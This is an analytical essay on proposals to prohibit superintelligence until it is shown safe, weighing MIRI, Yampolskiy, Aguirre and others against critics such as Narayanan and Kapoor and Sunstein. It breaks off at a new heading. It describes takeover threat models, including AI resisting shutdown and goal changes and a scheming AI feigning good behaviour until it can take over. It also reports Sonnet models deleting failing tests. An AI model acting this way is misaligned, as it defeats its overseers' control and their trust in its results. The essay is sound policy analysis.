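# Treating superintelligence as unsafe until shown safe: the precautionary argument and its critics

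## What is being proposed, and who proposes it?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two things are in place. One is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the other is strong support from the public. According to the accompanying context paragraph, many leading AI companies intend to build, within the coming decade, systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is what superintelligence usually means.

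People who seldom sign anything together signed the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's launch release under a later date, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the count on the Statement's site later passed 70,000. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety.

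A long list of signatories shows that many people share a worry, but not that the worry is correct. The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory argued in a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that superintelligence should be prevented "outright". Both readings are possible because the sentence's effect depends largely on how hard its two conditions are to meet.

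### The terms

Controllability is people's continuing ability to direct, correct and shut down a system. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers, or humanity, intend. A system can have one without the other. Operators might still be able to control a misaligned system if they notice the problem in time and can switch it off, while a system that treated people well but that nobody could overrule would be aligned but not controllable. Since the signatories ask for control as well as safety, evidence that a superintelligence would treat people well would not be enough for them.

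Definitions of superintelligence vary. Hardin's release refers to "most cognitive tasks", while the Statement refers to "essentially all". ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, uses "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which measures power rather than skill. In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office extends the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would include a machine that is only as good as people at most things, which most researchers would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a step short of superintelligence.

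In court, the side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if nobody does. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden and the standard is high, so a defendant about whom little is known goes free. AI development has mostly worked the same way, and a company may build a model unless somebody shows that it does harm. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would keep the burden on those who want to stop a model. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow their models, but only after the government deemed those models too dangerous.

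The Statement's signatories instead want a system to be treated as unsafe until adequate evidence shows otherwise. Who carries the burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Without enough evidence to settle the question, work goes ahead if the burden is on objectors and stops if it is on developers.

A proposal can shift the burden of proof without banning anything. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), a paper on whether general intelligence is an evolutionary advantage, puts the burden on the proponents of AGI to show that its risks are manageable, but denies that a prohibition follows. A conditional prohibition goes further and forbids the work until developers have met the burden.

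### From a six-month pause to a condition

The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March with 31,810 signatures to date, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the laboratories did not pause.

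The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposes no policy, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 Statement between these two. It goes further than naming a priority, but it would not restrict ordinary AI work. Mowshowitz also thinks the pause letter did lasting damage, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who raised the subject.

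The bigger change, I'd argue on the texts' behalf, is in how the restriction ends.

A timed pause ends on schedule regardless of what has been learned, while a conditional prohibition lasts until the required evidence exists, which could be soon or never. The 2023 letter's signatories already wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", with more confidence needed for larger potential effects. In 2025 the institute kept the condition but dropped the time limit. Others still make milder requests. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that the Center for AI Safety is to deliver to lawmakers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but sets no test of safety.

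The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the condition itself. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he said he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had thought the clause was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball had found a real difficulty, since a condition raises the question of which experiments, on which systems, could ever satisfy it, even though a flat ban on a distant machine need not affect today's laboratories.

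### Four choices

Anyone who wants to turn the presumption of danger into a working rule has four things to settle:

- which systems the rule covers;
- at which stage it applies: research, training (the long computation that produces a model), internal use by the developer, or release;
- what standard of proof it sets;
- who judges whether a developer has met that standard.

The Statement applies to the "development" of superintelligence and sets scientific consensus as the standard, but it does not say who decides whether that standard has been met. Its main allies have filled in the missing details differently.

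Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the burden of proving safety on developers and doubts that they can ever meet it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants a worldwide halt until researchers have solved alignment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team draft a treaty for such a halt and present it as one form that the Statement's prohibition could take. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 125 UK lawmakers, wants superintelligence prohibited by law. Its founder, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act before another "warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute but wrote *Keep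 the Future Human* (2025) in a personal capacity. He would have the law treat uncontrollable AGI as "abnormally dangerous" unless its developer can present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting. This legal category, which also covers explosives, would make developers liable for harm even when they were not at fault.

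Yampolskiy, Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI's Malo Bourgon are allies, and all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the call for a conditional prohibition, but their plans would have very different effects.

Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so a rule that takes effect in time must use other criteria to define which systems it covers. Aguirre uses two. One is the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. The other is computing power, with training capped at 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. By their estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so their treaty would forbid a new run of that size but let people keep using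 existing models.

ControlAI defines the systems it wants to ban by what they could do. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the UK bill ControlAI drafted, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. The bill also restricts precursors, the resources and techniques that lead towards superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, ControlAI's case for this approach, Leahy and Alfour argue that a country can safely ban superintelligence on its own. They think it should limit precursors such as computing power only once enough other countries have joined, because precursors have military and economic uses.

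Proposals differ on when developers must show that a system is safe. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy asks them to do so at deployment and throughout the system's working life. In an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, he and the lawyer Tam Hunt likewise ask for proof before real-world deployment, although they also favour an immediate pause. A test only at deployment would let a company train an unproven system and use it in-house. Aguirre thinks that is too late, because a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. He therefore proposes that, for full AGI below his computing cap, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training and then a safety case before deployment.

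Scher and colleagues would also limit research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, after four years a training run at the legal limit could match one that had once needed 81 times as much computation. A cap on computation would therefore become steadily less effective without limits on research.

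The proposals differ most on what standard of safety a developer must meet. Hunt and Yampolskiy hold that "only probabilistic confidence" is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. But Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the control problem has no solution and that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". If both claims are right, no developer could ever meet the standard, and the conditional prohibition would be permanent. Aguirre asks for a figure for the probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number", which an engineer could at least attempt to provide. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, that alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in their field and an established consensus that their methods work. Leahy and Alfour give no test for ending the ban.

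The Statement's signatories disagree at least as much about how safe superintelligence must be. In the launch release Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while Mowshowitz would accept a risk that is very low but not zero. The Statement also requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be done safely, whereas the 2026 declaration requires only consensus that it *can* be. A convincing method might be enough to show that it can be, but showing that it will be also requires predicting how particular companies, in a hurry, would apply that method.

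The proposals differ on who would judge safety. Aguirre relies on national regulators and the auditors they accredit, and would leave any lifting of the computing cap to international agreement. Scher and colleagues give the decision to an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, because no agreement could work without them. But those two governments would also have the most to gain from deciding early that the danger had passed. The *Nautilus* essay and the Statement name no judge. The Statement's second condition adds a difficulty, because the public might still refuse a system that scientists agreed was safe, or accept one before scientists did.

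## Why presume danger before harm has been shown?

All of these plans would stop companies from building a machine that has not yet hurt anybody. Advocates give their reasons in different orders, but the case for putting the burden of proof on developers rests on five premises:

1. A failure could be irreversible.
2. Nobody knows a method that gives reliable control over a system smarter than its overseers.
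3. Trial and error cannot supply one, because the first serious error may be the last.
4. People can undo a wrongful delay but not a wrongful launch.
5. Developers hold most of the evidence.

The premises justify different parts of the rule, so a critic who refutes one usually leaves the case for a milder rule intact. Irreversibility is the reason to act before any harm occurs. If people could repair the damage, governments could wait for it and make the developer pay. The lack of a reliable control method is the reason to restrain careful developers as well as careless ones, since if one existed, the law could require everyone to use it.

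Developers have to prove a system safe before they build it because trial and error can't be relied on. If it could, companies could build slightly stronger systems one after another and correct each in turn. While the evidence is inconclusive, stopping is the obvious default because launching could do permanent harm and waiting would not. If delay also did permanent harm, that default would no longer be obvious. The burden of proof falls on developers because they control the evidence. If a public laboratory could examine models as well as their makers can, a government could keep the presumption of danger and do the testing itself.

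None of the five premises is about how likely failure is. They could all be true of a danger with odds of one in a trillion, and a ban would still be silly. So the argument also depends on failure being likely enough to matter, and much of the disagreement is about how likely it is.

### Why a failure might be final

Scher and colleagues worry less about the dangers of AI as a tool than about a system that could permanently disempower humanity. Humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars, new biological weapons and even entrenched police states. But if a system gained the ability to disempower humanity for good, nobody could correct the mistake.

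In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Rob Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and three colleagues explain why a system might do this without malice. Their example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which takes pieces because that helps it win. It adapts its plan to whatever its opponent does and keeps playing to win. They expect any system that can finish long, difficult real-world tasks to behave similarly, because such tasks require persistence and skill at getting round obstacles. A shutdown is an obstacle to almost any goal, and so is an attempt to change the goal. Humans who could build a rival system are also an obstacle, while energy and raw materials help with nearly any goal.

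Some optimists reply with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this doesn't protect the weaker party once the stronger one can gain more by force than by trade. For example, people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

This reasoning applies to a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Whether it would have such goals depends on what developers can control.

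### Goals that nobody wrote

Companies build a modern AI system by writing a learning algorithm, rather than writing the system itself line by line. The algorithm adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well in training. Geoffrey Hinton compared designing such an algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The designers understand the training process far better than the system it produces. Researchers can sometimes find weights associated with a particular topic or behaviour, but according to Scher and colleagues, nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a chosen goal.

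MIRI divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem because training rewards a system's behavior but doesn't directly control its goals.

Evolution is MIRI's main analogy. Natural selection "trained" humans on one simple measure, roughly how well they passed on their genes, but people came to want things that used to go along with it rather than the measure itself. For example, they want sweet and fatty food, which was a good sign of nutrition before junk food existed. An AI system might likewise learn to pursue something that only accompanied its training target, and developers would see the difference only when the system's abilities or circumstances changed.

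In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher et al.), and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. MIRI believes that ways to build AI without this danger exist in principle, though finding them could take several generations of researchers. Its position therefore fits a conditional prohibition better than Yampolskiy's does, since he thinks the control problem cannot be solved.

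The evolution analogy is suggestive, but it is a single case, and MIRI concedes that deep learning finds its solutions much less randomly than natural selection does. Developers can also examine the result and retrain the system if they dislike it, which never happened in evolution. Whether that is enough depends on how well a system's behaviour in tests predicts its later behaviour.

### The first critical try

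MIRI thinks an AI system's good behavior so far predicts very little once the system is capable enough. A system that could take over is in a different situation from one that couldn't, and a clever system with bad goals would behave well until it had the chance. Similarly, watching a candidate for high office play a board game doesn't show whether the candidate would abuse power. The main training method, which rewards answers that human raters like, also works only while the raters can understand the answers. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in July 2023, when it admitted that it had no solution for controlling superintelligence and set up a team to work on the problem, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

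Some of the sharpest criticism of this step came from people who share many of MIRI's worries, in the comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, though, defended the essay by comparing AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However long the owners spend with the harmless baby, and however slowly it grows, one day it will be able to burn the city down. What they learned from the baby has to hold on that day, with no chance to test it beforehand.

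A critic replied that this describes almost every new use of anything, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic argued that to show a safety method will *probably* fail in a new setting, one has to name the feature of that setting that would break it. One such feature, according to the critic, is an AI that is already working against its overseers. It would hide its intentions until hiding them no longer helped it, so good test results would be weak evidence of safety. But the critic saw no reason why methods that had kept AIs from scheming should fail just when AIs became capable of a takeover.

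The defender of the dragon analogy thought that too many things would change at once. Suppose 24 things change, 12 of them appear earlier in weaker systems, and researchers foresee another six. The remaining six would still surprise everyone. These numbers are made up, and the critic's confidence also partly lacks evidence. Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the disagreement.

The thread does help clarify what the premise should say. One participant quoted an older objection to Yudkowsky by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that nothing can be learned before then. Advocates of a conditional prohibition should take the same position, because if work on weaker systems taught researchers nothing, developers could never gather the evidence the rule requires.

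One of the critics estimated that three years of AI at roughly human level, before any wildly superhuman systems, would make a takeover about a third as likely. The view that alignment is tractable rests mainly on the idea that researchers would use those roughly human-level systems to help with safety work, see which methods failed, and fix them. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for work as difficult as alignment. A defender in the thread added that current methods were already failing, since Anthropic's Sonnet models had deleted software tests they could not pass, and no company had stopped to fix the problem first. This is good evidence about how companies behave, but weaker evidence that nobody could solve the problem if they did stop.

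### Delay, launch and who knows what

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's technological lead and some added risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence poses even greater risks. A separate argument for waiting is that a halt can be lifted later, whereas a society that launches superintelligence too early may have no second chance.

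Developers can run a model before anyone else and decide which results to publish, and they have money at stake. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. That comparison supports making developers produce the evidence about safety, but it is an equally good reason not to let them judge it. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they may still not have enough evidence if MIRI is right that engineers cannot say why a model makes a given choice.

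### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Hinton has said he would tell governments the risk is 10 per cent within twenty years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought it was more than 50 per cent.

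Other figures that people still quote date from 2023. Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent. In a survey from the same year, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if somebody builds AI that can outperform humans at every task, while most respondents put the chance lower.

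These people estimated different things. Some meant extinction and others a broader catastrophe, and only some assumed that superintelligence arrives. But these differences cannot explain a spread from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

Advocates of precaution do not need high estimates of the risk. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, even a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify severe restrictions, so anyone who accepts the comparison has little reason to care whether Hinton's actual estimate is 10 or 50 per cent.

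Critics therefore have more to gain by denying that the numbers mean anything. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, a 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, observes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris and tend to dismiss it as speculative. Two computer scientists at Princeton have made a proper argument for that view.

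### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be enormous but spread over decades. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability turns into power on its own. People and institutions would have to hand over that power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do so slowly and think they can attach conditions.

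Part of their evidence is how organisations have treated earlier systems. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how far each round of trials could expand. A system has to do well on minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would fail at that earlier stage.

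This is a kind of burden of proof, but it applies when someone puts a system to use. The disagreement with the Statement's signatories is over whether building the system is already dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with measures that engineers know well, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting each program to the access it needs. They call deceptive behaviour during testing an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. If they are right, control does not require solving alignment, and the second premise fails.

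Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They also argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing risks from the most advanced AI, goes further and argues that nobody can even list the possible events to assign probabilities to.

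"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of prohibition. It argues that restricting who may build advanced AI would concentrate power over it, which would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that even if hospitals adopt AI slowly, an AI company can use a new model for AI research as soon as it has one, without approval from any outside institution. The group expects this to start recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. The resulting systems could then help their makers overcome the other barriers. The group also doubts that ordinary security would hold against such systems. Measures that stop common criminals do not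 stop a national intelligence agency, and agencies that face such opponents worry above all about their own people's loyalty.

The AI Futures Project denies that the danger from superintelligence is much more speculative than the danger of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. The group also points out that in early March 2020 many sensible people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to plan for.

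The group has the stronger argument on this point. Research could show the risk to be zero or large, so calling it speculative is no reason to act as if research had already shown it to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that nobody should treat "10 per cent" as an accident statistic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor declined to reply in detail. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that the response mostly talked past them. They argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They added that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. That admission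 is awkward because their policy depends on their being right, although they could fairly say the same about their opponents' policies.

### Does the argument multiply weak steps?

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios all involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", so that catastrophe is avoided if any one step fails. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. MIRI's argument has at least four steps: somebody builds superintelligence, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are wrong, and it can defeat human resistance. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. To reach MIRI's 90 per cent, the steps would have to average more than 97 per cent.

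Yampolskiy answers that there are many routes to a dangerous system, including deliberately building one, so closing one route does little to show safety. MIRI argues similarly that most goals a superintelligence might have would be bad for people, and that not knowing which it will have is no reason to think it will be safe. Both replies are reasons to assign particular steps a higher probability, since a step is more likely if it can happen in many ways, but the probabilities of the steps must still be multiplied together.

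Shermer's objection therefore seriously weakens MIRI's figure but does much less to weaken the presumption of danger. Under the nuclear comparison, a risk of one in a thousand would already call for severe restrictions, and even 6 per cent is about sixty times that. To refute the presumption this way, a critic must argue that at least one of the steps is very unlikely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

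### The dispute in 2026

One testable prediction from Narayanan and Kapoor was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why that limit would be at the human level.

If AI systems do no better than teams of professional forecasters over many contests, that will be decent evidence for a ceiling near human performance. If they do clearly better, one of the few checkable claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay will have turned out to be wrong. Neither result would show that a system could escape control.

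The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5 per cent, but disagreed with them about safety. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological risks, and thought that AI's unforeseen abilities could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they require.

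They were writing about misuse, and their test gives a different result for loss of control. A conditional prohibition does act on anticipated harm. But a company would be directly responsible if its own system escaped its control, and a legislature could pass the prohibition in the ordinary way.

Kapoor and Narayanan also question whether wrongful restrictions are easy to undo. They fear that limits on AI would have to grow as capabilities advance, and would permanently expand what governments may forbid people to build, publish and research. This is a serious challenge to the premise that delay is reversible, but one of their own examples suggests that restrictions can be undone. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions,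 and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

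## Is the precautionary principle a sound basis for the rule?

The precautionary principle is a long-standing rule in environmental law for acting before harm is proven. West Germany based policy on it in the 1970s, calling it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and the European Union has it in its treaties. Supporters often cite asbestos. Governments waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

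Three Hong Kong law professors, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle, applied through the human right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. But they describe a duty to regulate, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition. Whether the principle can support a prohibition depends on which version of it is used.

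### Weak and strong versions

Any version of the precautionary principle has to specify a kind of damage, a state of knowledge and a remedy. The standard examples are the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 UN conference, and the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. Both appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The superintelligence Statement also has these three parts.

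| | Damage | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions; proponents carry the burden of proof |
| Superintelligence (2025) | Not specified | No broad consensus that it will be safe and controllable | Prohibit development |

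Under the Rio Declaration, a government may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, though it may still object that a measure costs too much. The Wingspread Statement goes further by calling on governments to act and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses fellow law professor Richard Stewart's division of the principle into four versions. Under the mildest, uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, and the third requires the best available technology. The fourth, which Stewart calls prohibitory, bans any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses "no appreciable risk". The presumption that superintelligence is unsafe applies this version to one technology. The Statement goes further by calling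 for public support as well as proof of safety.

The version of the precautionary principle that governments accepted in 1992 was a weak one, so their agreement can't be used to defend the ban. Sunstein thinks the weak versions are sensible, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A critic could accept all of this and conclude that what we know about superintelligence justifies disclosure but not controls.

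A strong version is still less extreme than it sounds. The Encyclopedia's article calls it a misconception that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty; they have to prove it to some threshold, which is open to debate. Presuming danger also doesn't require believing in it. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100. They use this figure until they have a better one, without thinking that people are exactly 100 times as sensitive. Presuming danger also gives companies a reason to look for evidence, whereas a company that may sell anything nobody has proved harmful is better off not looking.

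### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein attacks the strong form, which he takes to require regulating any possible risk that passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, even at high cost. He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so his objection is that the principle gives no guidance rather than that it is too cautious.

A rule against possible harm would forbid both the old limit on arsenic in American drinking water, 50 parts per billion, and the proposed new limit of 10. The lower limit might have saved anywhere from five to more than a hundred lives a year, and would have cost over $200 million a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and send people to private wells with even more arsenic in them.

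A rule against every action that carries a plausible risk would forbid both building superintelligence and banning it. Building it might kill everyone. If it isn't built, people it would have cured might die, and a ban in some countries might move the work to others that take less care.

Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because of common biases. They mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its likelihood, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. This explanation fits superintelligence only in part. Someone who ignores cures that never arrive is probably giving losses more weight than missed gains. But nobody can remember an AI takeover except from films, so judging danger by what comes easily to mind should make people worry too little about one.

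According to the Encyclopedia, the economist Alan Randall replies that the objection assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting usually balance. Advocates of the ban can easily reject the first assumption by limiting the principle to risks of extinction or permanent loss of control. The loss of cures, however many, would then not trigger it.

Sunstein himself moved in this direction. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and that some dangers have no known odds. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds the principle that when harm would be irreversible, regulators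 who don't know how large or likely it is should pay to keep their options open.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) compares taking precautions against irreversible harm to buying land with gold that is too expensive to mine today. The buyer pays for the right to decide later whether to mine it. He concedes that "irreversible" is ambiguous, since an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered either. The losses that matter for his argument are those that remove choices people may want once they know more.

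A conditional prohibition on superintelligence seems to keep the option of deciding later, when more is known. It delays any benefits, so it is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime. This gives extra weight to Dean Ball's worry that existing research might not survive a rule of "until proven safe". A ban that also stopped research on control would delay the benefits while preventing the learning that could justify the delay.

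### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a core version of the principle that avoids Sunstein's objection. He based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, with option A you either win $100 or get shot, and with option B you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, B is the sensible choice.

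As a general rule for life, maximin is hopeless. Offered a choice between a gamble worth 15 or 5 and another worth 7 or 6, it takes the second, to protect a single point. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, plus one of his own:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The choosers care little for anything they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
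3. The other options could end in something unacceptable.
4. The threat is realistic.

Superintelligence meets the third condition more clearly than climate change, Gardiner's own main case, because the outcome is the end of humanity. The second condition, however, refers to a *guaranteed* minimum, and Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reads Gardiner as requiring that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe. On that reading, a ban meets the condition only if it is sure to work, and a ban that some governments ignore is not.

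In his later essay *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and finds no basis for an answer. The economist Milton Friedman denied that such cases exist, because people act as if they assigned a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't help either, because the chance of disaster then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. It is a half if there are two outcomes and a third if there are three.

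The essay also warns that total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a risk. Expert estimates of AI catastrophe vary so widely that they set almost no bounds. The first condition is therefore largely met, but an advocate who relies on it can't also quote Geoffrey Hinton's 50 per cent as a measurement. Advocates who do trust the figures need a different argument. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates pessimism about unknown odds from the view that worse scenarios deserve more weight, which does not require the odds to be unknown.

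Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, reports that scholars on all sides agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, not "a far-fetched fantasy". The bioethicist David Resnik lists signs of a plausible threat, including coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and precision. MIRI's case for catastrophe does well on coherence and explanatory power. Its analogy with evolution is disputed, and it has no precedent and little precision. The case probably still meets the requirement, since Resnik does not say a plausible threat must be likely, and even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call the risk speculative, say only that it *might* be zero.

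Gardiner's conditions for applying the precautionary principle are easy to meet, and their record is poor. In 2006 he thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met them, and others had said much the same of nuclear power. One writer says both examples now "look badly out of date".

### Who cares little for the gains?

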